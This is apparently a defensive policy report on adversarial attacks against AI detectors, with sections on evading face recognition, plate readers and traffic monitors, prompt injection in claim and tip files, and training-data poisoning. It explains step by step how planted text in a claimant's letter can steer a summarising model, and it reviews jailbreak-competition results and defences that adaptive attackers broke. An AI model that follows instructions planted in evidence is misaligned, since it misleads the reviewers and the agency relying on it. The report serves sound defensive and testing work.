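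Three recent studies each measured an attack under both easy and hard conditions. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) attacked a number-plate reader. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) attacked two face-recognition models. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) disguised internet traffic to evade software that identifies an application by the first packets of a connection.

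| Target | Effect measured | Easier conditions | Closer to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-plate reader | Fall in correct readings | 72.5% | 49.2% |
| Face recognition, model used to develop the attack | Failed recognition | 69–81% | 63–72% |
| Face recognition, unfamiliar model | Failed recognition | 86–87% | 92–99% |
| Traffic classifier, first dataset | Traffic that passed as a chosen application | 82.0% | 33.2% |
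| Traffic classifier, second dataset | Traffic that passed as a chosen application | 81.8% | 5.6% |

Fooling number-plate and face recognition was easier with a stored image than with a real camera. With network traffic, the software did well when it could see up to 30 packets before altering any of them, but much worse when it had to alter each packet before the next arrived. Wu and colleagues studied censorship, where the sender controls both ends of the connection, so their success rates don't apply to intrusion detection.

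The effect shrank in four of the five rows, by amounts ranging from a few percentage points to nearly the whole effect. The fifth row is an exception partly because Kaznacheev and colleagues used two different measures. In the stored images, they counted a failure when a face no longer matched the person's own photograph, but in the video they counted frames in which the model misidentified the person. An agency therefore can't take a published success rate on stored data and reduce it by a standard amount.

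An attack can lose almost all its effect when the altered data is saved to a file. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) reproduced an attack that adjusts the timing of packets until malicious traffic gets a harmless score. It worked on data in the computer's memory, but when they saved the altered traffic as an ordinary file and read it back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious level. Saving the file rounds packet times to whole microseconds and prevents them from running backwards, which undid part of the attack.

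*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that attack success rates measured on feature tables systematically overstate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. But it cites an attack on live traffic that evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

### Face recognition against watchlists

Avoiding a match on a police watchlist is easier than impersonating someone in a remote identity check, because an impostor has to resemble one particular victim, while a person on the watchlist only has to stop looking like themselves.

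Kaznacheev and colleagues tested a printed item on ten volunteers, who wore it while walking towards a camera in 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors. The researchers had developed the item using only the similarity scores that one model returned, and it worked even better on a second model that they had not used in development. Their use of the scores suggests a simple precaution, which is not to show exact scores to anyone outside the agency.

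The experiment used research models rather than a police system, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. They give no error rate for the same volunteers without the item, so some of the second model's failures may have been ordinary mistakes. That model was fragile, since a plain grey shape covering part of the face defeated it 16 to 24% of the time in the tests on stored images.

Failure in single frames also overstates an attacker's chance of getting past a camera. A camera records a passer-by many times, and one good match is enough for an alert. If the system misses the person in a share *m* of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses them in all *k* frames is:

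*m*ᵏ

Over ten frames, a miss rate of 72% per frame gives only a 4% chance of getting past, while a miss rate of 99% gives a 90% chance. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chances will be higher than the formula gives, but the large difference between the two cases remains.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) make a similar argument in their review of the field, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*. Early studies tested whether an attack could make a detector miss a person in a single image. In 2019, for example, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a printed patch could hide the person holding it from a person detector. Surveillance systems also track people from frame to frame, so a tester also needs to check whether the system recovers the person's identity later. Dela Cruz and colleagues add that some wearable attacks work only when the wearer activates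 them. Until then, a guard may see nothing unusual in how the system behaves.

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) comes closer to testing real products, with tests on commercial face-recognition services and a real camera. But testing a commercial service that compares two photographs doesn't reproduce the conditions of a police operation, which has a watchlist, a crowd and trained officers.

Police forces publish figures on how often facial recognition flags the wrong person. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the 12 months to September 2025 and had ten false alerts, using a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Greater Manchester Police claims one misidentification in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial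 recognition deployments despite opposition*.

These are the forces' own counts, and they cover only people the system flagged. They don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because nobody knows who those people were. A force could measure this by adding consenting volunteers to a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd, some in authorised disguises.

### Baggage X-ray

A smuggler controls what goes into a bag and how it is packed. Surface patterns that confuse a camera barely show up on an X-ray, which records the shape and density of objects that overlap in the picture. To fool the scanner, the smuggler therefore has to add solid objects.

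*X-Adv*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, designed objects that made detectors miss prohibited items in the same bag, and tested them physically as well as in simulation. The detectors were research models that examine flat X-ray images. Many airport scanners build a three-dimensional image, so an object that hides something from one direction may not hide it from another. Governments generally keep the results of tests on certified scanners secret, so there is little public evidence of how well such attacks would work at an airport.

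Newer work on baggage has also made it easier to test detectors against ordinary concealment. The dataset behind *STING-BEE* (2025) includes prohibited items that researchers deliberately hid behind other belongings, which makes for a more realistic test than pictures in which the item lies in plain view. But a detector that finds these hidden items might still fail on objects designed to fool it.

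### Weapons detectors and number-plate readers

AI weapons detection can fail without an attack on the AI. The best-known case involves Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving customers by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The complaint described a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about its products and let some schools cancel their contracts.

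The FTC's case was about marketing, and the knife was an ordinary weapon. A school that had tested only sophisticated evasion would have missed the more serious problem, which was that the scanner could miss ordinary weapons. A tester can distinguish poor basic detection from successful evasion by sending the same item through with and without a disguise. Suppose a scanner misses 20 of 100 undisguised knives and 30 of 100 disguised ones. The disguise accounts for 10 of the 30 misses, and the other 20 would probably have happened anyway. Such a scanner needs better basic detection before a defence against evasion.

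Number-plate readers have been easier to study, because anyone can download one and print something to put on a car. Kalidasu and Ganapathy attacked one open-source reader without covering or altering the plate. They spent less than $100, excluding the cost of evaluation, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code. They argue that using the attack on the road is legal in Texas, so police would find it hard to deal with under existing law.

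The attack's effect depended heavily on light. Correct readings fell by 60% in full sun and by 49.2% across all conditions. At night with a camera flash, they rose by 35%, perhaps because the attack made the plate easier to locate. A supplier that tested only at night could have concluded that the attack improves plate reading. In 13.8% of the physical images, the attack also made the system report a different plate that the researchers had chosen, an error that could lead police to an innocent driver.

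All of this required full access to the model, and the researchers tailored the attack to one car, one plate and one reader. They chose not to try it on commercial systems to avoid enabling real harm. An agency can therefore keep its supplier's model files secret and have an officer compare the plate, make and colour of the car with the registration before anyone acts on a reading.

### Network intrusion detection

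An intrusion detector scores traffic by features such as the size, number and timing of packets. The sender controls most of these, but altered traffic must still be valid, just as an altered claim must. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack must also still work. An attacker who floods a website to make it unavailable gains nothing by slowing the flood to avoid detection, because a slow flood does no harm.

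Their method builds traffic one packet at a time to respect both limits, and it evaded detectors in an average of 92.78% of cases across three public datasets. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and learns only whether traffic gets through. They report success rates above 96.65% against six existing detection methods in 80 scenarios. Neither result comes from a government's live network.

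The attacker in the second study learns from being blocked. A monitor that only alerts staff gives attackers less to learn from, but it also lets the attack continue until someone responds. An agency might reasonably block the most dangerous traffic immediately and only record the doubtful cases. It should also look for the series of trial connections that this attack requires.

Some successful evasion mostly reflects a fragile model, which the evasion rate alone cannot show. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared planned changes to traffic statistics with random noise of the same maximum size. On one dataset, at the largest size tested, the planned changes fooled XGBoost, the decision-tree model described earlier, in 64.7% of cases, compared with 26.1% for noise. Another model, on another dataset, failed almost equally often under both, so almost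 any disturbance of that size would have broken it. The tests did not enforce network rules, so the rates measure how the models handle altered statistics, which may not match traffic an intruder could send.

Defences need the same scrutiny as attacks. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two tools to spot traffic with altered timing, and each caught over 98% of it, but these results don't show how much safer a real network would be. One tool examined the data in memory, before saving it had undone the attack. The other examined the saved traffic, which the original monitor would probably have caught anyway. Both tools were also tested against an attacker who didn't know they existed.

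### When nearly every alarm is false

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 29% in the running example. It falls much further when threats are this rare. If *t* is the share of cases that are real threats, *d* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless cases flagged, precision is:

*td* / (*td* + (1 − *t*)*f*)

Suppose an airport scans 10 million bags a year and one contains a bomb. The airport's detector catches 95% of bombs and flags 2% of harmless bags, so it raises about 200,000 false alarms a year. About one alarm in 210,000 is real. An operator who checks 100 alarms a shift for 200 shifts a year would expect to see a real bomb about once a decade. Even if the airport cut false alarms by 90%, only about one alarm in 21,000 would be real.

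An operator who has cleared thousands of false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If operators missed 30% of the bombs that the detector flagged, the checkpoint would catch 66.5% of bombs rather than 95%. Trained staff should do better when an alarm marks the suspicious area, but real bombs are much rarer than one in 100, which could raise the miss rate.

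Many airports respond by inserting artificial threat images into the pictures of real bags. If the software inserted one for every 50 alarms, the operator in this example would see two a shift, and the airport would learn how often each operator misses them. This tests the operator's attention but not the scanner, because the software adds the threat after the scan. Operators may also learn to recognise the artificial images.

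Most alerts can be correct even when few passers-by are on a watchlist, as long as the system wrongly flags even fewer. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites a police trial in Western Australia that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. About 96% of the alerts were right because the system wrongly flagged only about one person in 113,000, while at least one in 4,500 was on the list. If it had wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it would have produced about 900 false alerts, and only 18% of all alerts would have been right.

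The police may have achieved this by setting a strict threshold, but the published figures, like London's, don't show how many wanted people the system missed.

### A covert trial

In a covert trial, testers send harmless imitations of threats through a working system whose operators don't know when to expect them. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That result was for whole checkpoints, including staff, so readers couldn't tell from it which part had failed. A more useful trial would follow these steps.

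1. **Get written authority and make the trial safe.** Use inert items. Tell the few people who could stop the trial, including whoever commands any armed officers on site.
2. **Vary the conditions.** List the distances, angles, light levels, crowds, bags and cameras that occur in normal use, and choose among them at random. For a network monitor, send the traffic across a copy of the network with real equipment.
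3. **Send each item in several versions.** Include an undisguised version, one with an arbitrary alteration and one with a planned evasion. Count an evasion only if the item or traffic could still do harm.
4. **Hold back some types of attack.** Neither the supplier nor the team that trains the model should see them before the trial.
5. **Follow every item to the end.** Record whether the detector raised an alarm, whether the operator acted on it and whether the search found the item.
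6. **Count false alarms on ordinary traffic** over the same period and at the same settings.
7. **Report misses and false alarms per thousand**, with a margin of error, for each type of item and each condition.

Suppose testers carry 200 items past a weapons detector. The detector misses 18 (90 per thousand), and operators wave through 12 of the 182 it flags (66 per thousand). Together they miss 30 of the 200, or 150 per thousand, with a margin of error of about 50 per thousand either way. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 91% of weapons, even though the building would stop only 85%. If 50,000 ordinary visitors set off 1,500 alarms in the same period, the false alarm rate is 30 per thousand.

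A test has to include harmless cases, because if it contains only attacks, every alarm is correct by definition. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) therefore mixed 15,000 altered attack connections with 15,000 untouched normal ones. Even an equal mix overstates the share of alarms that would be correct in real use, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. On a network with 50 million connections a day, one false alarm per thousand connections means 50,000 false alarms a day.

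### A second sensor or a stronger model

An airport that wants fewer misses can buy a better model for its existing scanner or add a sensor that works on a different principle. Suppose the scanner in the earlier example misses 50 bombs per thousand and falsely flags 20 harmless bags per thousand. The better model would halve the misses to 25 without adding false alarms. The added sensor, used alone, would be worse than the existing scanner, missing 200 bombs per thousand and falsely flagging 20 harmless bags per thousand.

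If either sensor can raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of bombs. False alarms rise from 200,000 to 396,000 a year. At two minutes each, the extra alarms would occupy between three and four full-time employees.

The case for the second sensor is stronger when someone is trying to fool the scanner. Suppose an attacker makes the scanner miss 80% of bombs. If the second sensor still misses only its usual 20%, the pair misses 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. A stronger model that was fooled half as often would still miss 40%. But if the same trick also raises the second sensor's misses to 80%, the pair misses 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

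Research on network monitors offers some support for using a second kind of evidence. *IDSMorph* (2026) describes a detector that examines both the form of the traffic and the order in which each machine contacts particular services. Imitating normal packets reduced its performance by less than two percentage points, because the pattern of contacts still looked abnormal. Performance fell by less than three points when the attack also imitated observed user behaviour. The paper warns that an attacker who copied every normal contact could remove this evidence, though an intruder who behaved exactly like an ordinary user might not achieve much.

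Thermal cameras often back up ordinary ones at night, but Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that work on both at once. They suggest taking a closer look when the two images don't match, such as when a person appears in only one.

How the agency combines the sensors matters as much as which sensors it chooses. Many checkpoints use the second sensor only to recheck bags that the first has flagged. This cuts false alarms sharply, but the second sensor can't catch a bomb that the first one missed. Rechecking only flagged cases suits decisions such as whether to stop a person in the street, where a false alarm does serious harm and a miss is rarely fatal. For bombs, both sensors need to examine every bag.

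For a system that faces deliberate evasion, adding a different kind of sensor is probably a better purchase than spending more on the model, provided the agency has tested the two sensors together. Suppose that in 200 trials the first sensor misses 20 items and the second misses 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same item about four times. If they both miss the same 18 items, the second sensor catches only two of the 20 that the first missed, and the money would be better spent on the model.

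## Protecting language models that read claims, tips and case files

Much of what an agency holds about a suspected fraud is free text, such as claimants' letters, notes of phone calls and tips from the public. Detectors that score fixed fields make little use of this text, so agencies have begun to give it to language models. This exposes the models to prompt injection, because some of the people who write the text want to influence the result.

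### Where language models meet strangers' text

The clearest public example is at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, which began using a language model to process tips in May 2025. The model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Analysts see the summary before they review the details. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes two more uses at the agency. One extracts information from warrants and criminal records for deportation officers, and the other helps staff write code and query databases.

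*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys roles that researchers have proposed for language models: classifying cases, retrieving evidence, writing explanations, assisting reviewers and acting as agents. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a database or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. Most of the survey's 18 sources on fraud and investigation included no adversarial testing, and none gave clear figures for the time or cost of each decision.

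Other government systems collect the same kind of text without any confirmed use of a language model. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Treasury planning online system for people to report suspected fraud* described fraud.gov, where the public can report suspected fraud in federal programmes. Treasury staff will decide whether to forward each tip to an agency, an inspector general or the police. The article doesn't mention AI. In October, the Treasury secretary promised up to $30,000 for a tip that leads to a conviction or enforcement action, according to Cohen (2026) on NewsBreak. The reward gives tipsters a reason to make their reports more persuasive, whether a person or a model sorts them.

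The Threat Disruption Center, which deals with fraud against individuals, may be closer to automated sorting. Its main technical supplier, TRM Labs, has a government contract worth about $95 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. The company's chief executive said it was "looking at" how AI could triage victims' reports fast enough to recover their money. He didn't specify a language model, but if the company uses one, the model will have to process whatever people write in those reports.

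### How evidence becomes an instruction

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to summarise case files and rate their risk. An injection would work as follows.

1. The agency's developers write instructions telling the model to summarise the file, list any contradictions and give a risk rating.
2. The software adds the claim form, the employer's record and the claimant's letter, and sends everything to the model as one sequence of text.
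3. The model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the whole sequence, then the one after that. Nothing in this process reliably separates the agency's instructions from the claimant's evidence.
4. If the letter contains text phrased as a direction about how to treat the file, the model may follow it as if the agency had written it.
5. The summary leaves out a contradiction or gives a lower rating, and a reviewer who relies on it releases the payment.

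The claimant doesn't need access to the agency's computers, and the forged documents don't have to convince a person if nobody reads them closely. The harm depends mainly on what the agency lets the model do.

| Permission | What planted text could cause |
|---|---|
| Summarise one file | A misleading summary, which a reviewer may still catch |
| Set a category or priority | A fraud report in a queue that nobody reads |
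| Search other files | Other people's details in the output |
| Send messages or edit records | A false letter or a changed bank account |
| Pay or close a case | A loss before any person is involved |

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, lists software for identity and anti-money-laundering checks among the most exposed systems, because this software takes in outside text and can act on it.

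Official risk labels can understate the risks in the first two rows of the table. US policy treats an AI use as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. DHS classes the ICE tip system as not high-impact. FedScoop reports that DHS also exempted 46 other uses in its inventory that the policy presumes to be high-impact, mostly on the grounds that they only support decisions. But if analysts rarely open a tip whose summary looks dull, the summary has in effect determined what happens to that tip. An agency can check for this by recording how often staff open the original tips.

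### How often planted text works

Experiments with hidden text in documents have had mixed results. Many concern peer review, because some researchers hid instructions in their papers, in white text on a white page, to get favourable reviews from language models. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one such instruction and couldn't show that it worked, since the model already gave the paper a very high rating without it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden instructions had no effect when the author asked a model for criticism, but *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an experiment in which hidden instructions inflated ratings. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) compared PDF files with no planted text, visible planted text and hidden planted text, and found that hidden text significantly changed models' answers to simple questions.

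The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Participants planted text in material such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. About 3% of attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

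The researchers then took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models, including some that had not been in the competition.

| Model | Success per attempt in the competition | Success of the saved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 (reasoning version) | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

Dziemian and colleagues call the competition rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Unlike a claimant, participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action to aim for and got an immediate response.

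Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a system exposed to attackers who keep trying, because the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent, a ring that submits 200 different planted texts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) that at least one works. The ring can then reuse that text. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

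A fraud ring may not need to test its attacks on the agency's own system. The attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. The ICE tip system uses commercially available models, so an outsider could probably develop an injection on the same model or a similar one before sending it. This makes injection easier to rehearse than evading a private detector, where each attempt requires submitting a real claim.

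The competition is a poor guide to how often planted text would merely soften a summary, because 39 of its 41 scenarios required a harmful action. Suppliers have since released newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, so an agency can ask its supplier for the latest result for the exact model it plans to use.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

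Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against an attacker who could revise each attempt in response to the last one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but in the new tests most of them failed more than 90% of the time. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, but the following three address prompt injection.

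| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that look for injections did little better. The adaptive attack got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have stopped many legitimate documents.

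These attackers had no tight limit on computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score. But in a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers with limited information collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which would include a lone claimant who copies text from the internet.

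Training a model on hand-written attacks may likewise fail to protect it against new ones, even in the same scenario, according to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attacks and refined its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret they had been given.

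That code had an easier task than a fraud reviewer, because it could search each answer for a known secret. An agency could use the same method to keep another claimant's bank account number out of a summary. But a program can't detect that a summary has left out a fact unless the agency specified in advance which facts must appear.

*SIEVE* (2025) describes a defence that scores each action by its possible consequences, from low for reading a record to high for an irreversible or financial action. The defence cut attackers' success rate to below 2% on Kimi K2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-4.1-mini, but the test used a fixed attack, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. The scoring is useful in any case because each score depends only on the tool, so nothing a claimant writes can make a payment score as low as a search.

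### Can developers patch the flaw?

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argues that developers probably can't prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

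A language model has no equivalent place to put the data. Developers can mark some text as evidence or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still predicts its output from all the text together. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. He concludes that agencies should reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

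The competition results suggest that training can reduce the risk a good deal. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, and fewer of the saved attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor. These results qualify the argument but don't refute it, because no model resisted every attack.

A stronger reply is that developers can secure the system around the model. David C himself points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who design systems that constrain an agent's actions from outside. Planted text might then confuse the model but be unable to trigger a payment. This doesn't protect the model's judgement, because the model has to read a claimant's letter to summarise it, and the letter can distort the summary. An agency can nearly eliminate unauthorised actions, but it has to manage misleading summaries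 as a continuing source of error.

### Limiting what planted text can reach

David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. The rule came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A claimant can't search other people's files or approve a payment, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while it processes the claimant's letter.

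For the benefits agency, this leads to a division of work.

**Removing hidden content.** Software can find hidden text by turning each page into an image, extracting the visible text and comparing it with the text stored in the file. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a method of detecting hidden prompts and reports real examples from research papers, a book chapter and web pages. The agency should keep the original document, because concealed instructions may be evidence of fraud. But a mismatch proves little by itself, since scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. Removing hidden text also leaves visible instructions in place, such as one on page 30 that a busy reviewer may never reach.

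**Models with access to tools should not read untrusted text.** A model without tools extracts facts from the letter into fixed fields, such as the employer's name, the dates of work and the earnings. Code checks that the date fields contain dates and the amount fields contain numbers. Ordinary software then uses the fields to search the employer's records for this case only. If the agency later wants an agent to plan the investigation, the agent should receive the checked fields but not the letter.

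**Restricting the output** limits what planted text can do. The ICE system, for example, uses a fixed list of categories, so planted text can't create a new one. It could still cause the model to choose the wrong category, and the summary remains free text. An agency that sorts tips this way should have staff read a random sample of the low-priority ones in full.

**The model should not have the power to make payments or close cases.** The agency should enforce this through the permissions of the account that the model uses, because an attacker's text may override an instruction never to approve payments.

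**Logging every input.** David C suggests logging enough data to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need to refine their text, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. If staff find planted text in one file, they can also search the log for similar text. The log will contain a lot of personal information, so the agency needs to restrict access to it and delete entries on a schedule.

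### Tying each statement to evidence

Fixed fields work well for dates and amounts, but a reviewer also wants to know why a case looks suspicious. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested a way to control such explanations in anti-money-laundering work. Banks' monitoring software raises far more alerts than staff can investigate, so someone must quickly decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one.

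Their system collects the relevant transactions, customer details and policies, and gives each item an identifier. The language model must then fill in a structured record with a recommendation, a level of confidence and a short explanation. Every paragraph must cite at least one item, and the record lists supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. A program rejects any record that cites an item that doesn't exist or contains a wrong amount or date, and the model tries again.

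The last stage checks whether the explanation reflects the basis for the recommendation. The software removes an important piece of evidence or changes a key fact, then runs the model again. If the model still cites the missing item, or its recommendation doesn't change as expected, the original explanation probably didn't describe how the model reached its recommendation.

| Method | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | Citations to real items | Statements supported by their citations |
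|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.69 | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| Language model with cited evidence | 0.71 | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% |
| Same, with checks on altered evidence | 0.75 | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% |

The language model alone ranked alerts worse than the graph neural network, and more than a third of its citations referred to items that didn't exist. Most of the improvement came from giving it the evidence and requiring citations. The full system also reduced wrong figures from 11% to 3% and invented policies from 14% to 2%.

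The tests used mainly synthetic alerts, and Torres and colleagues describe their language models only by size and type, so a buyer can't assume a given product would do as well. The scores also don't measure resistance to attack. The researchers list prompt injection as a risk, but they tested difficult evidence using documents that were incomplete or mildly contradictory, without planted instructions. A model that cited a forged payslip would score perfectly on both citation measures, because the payslip is a real item in the file and contains the cited figure.

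Citations improve security more if the agency also labels each item by who controls it, using the sources in its threat model. Program code can then require any low-risk rating to cite at least one third-party record, such as the employer's tax filing, so that a claimant's letter alone is not enough.

The agency could adapt the removal check too, by running the model a second time without the claimant's documents. If the model rates the file as high risk without them and low risk with them, a person should read them. A similar defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. But both of MELON's runs include the untrusted text, so an attacker can write text that affects each run differently. The agency's second run would contain nothing the claimant had submitted. Honest letters also explain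 suspicious facts, so a difference between the ratings should lead to a closer reading rather than a refusal.

### A test with 200 files

To measure the remaining risk, the agency can run the same files through the model with and without planted text. It should choose confirmed frauds that the model has previously rated as high risk, each with a known contradiction, such as a payslip that disagrees with the employer's record. Otherwise the planted text may be unable to improve the rating, as in *Publish to Perish*, where the rating was already as favourable as the attacker could want.

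Suppose the agency runs 200 such files and gets these results.

| Files out of 200 (invented) | Unaltered | With planted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating fell below high risk | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Summary omitted the known contradiction | 8 | 36 | 28 |
| Model attempted an unauthorised action | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unauthorised action succeeded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unaltered files are needed for comparison because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Six ratings fell without any attack, so the planted text probably caused about 24 of the 30 changes, or 12% of the files.

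The agency should count the failures separately, since they have different remedies. It can deal with changed ratings by requiring third-party evidence, and with omissions by adding a compulsory field that compares the payslip with the employer's record. For attempted actions, it should review the model's permissions, even if the controls blocked all three. A single "attack success rate" would also hide any file in which the rating stayed high but the summary left out the reason.

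In the running example, 800 of the 2,780 claims flagged each month are fraudulent. If every fraudster planted text, the summaries would omit the key contradiction in an extra 14% of these fraud cases, or 112. If reviewers missed half of those, the agency would pay 56 more fraudulent claims a month and lose $280,000. Reviewers could instead check the employer's record themselves for every flagged claim. At five minutes per claim, this would take about 232 hours a month, the work of one or two employees, so the summary shouldn't replace the check at this agency.

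The zero in the last row needs its own test. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 200 files would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and that limit applies only to texts like the ones tested. It is better for an engineer to test the permissions directly, by logging in with the model's account and trying to pay a claim, close a case and open another claimant's file. The system should refuse every time, whatever the model has read.

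To test the ratings and summaries, the agency should start with published attacks, then have a red team that knows the system's design revise the planted text over several rounds. It should report the first and last rounds separately, because the first is a rough guide to what casual attackers could achieve and the last to what an organised ring could. For example, the planted text might change 24 ratings in the first round and 90 in the tenth. The agency should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update can strengthen or weaken its resistance to injection.

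## Protecting training data and fraud labels

Corrupting a detector's training data can do wider harm than evasion or prompt injection. Those attacks help the cases that an attacker submits, but corrupted training data may change how the detector scores everyone after the next retraining.

### How missed fraud becomes "honest" data

The agency in the running example records the 200 frauds it misses each month as honest and later trains its detector on those records. After a year, the training data contains 9,600 frauds labeled correctly and 2,400 labeled honest. The wrong labels are only 0.2% of the 1.2 million records, but they account for a fifth of the fraud.

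Tax authorities have the same problem. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, studied firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market. Officials had confirmed fraud at a few firms, but the rest had either never had an audit or had passed one that might have missed something. The researchers therefore treat those firms as unlabelled rather than honest, and estimate η, the share of fraud that goes unrecorded. If *p* is the true chance that a firm is fraudulent, the chance that the records show it as fraudulent is:

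(1 − η)*p*

With η at 20%, as in the running example, claims with a true 10% chance of fraud would be recorded as fraud only 8% of the time. The records understate every claim's risk by the same proportion, so the agency can still review the riskiest claims first.

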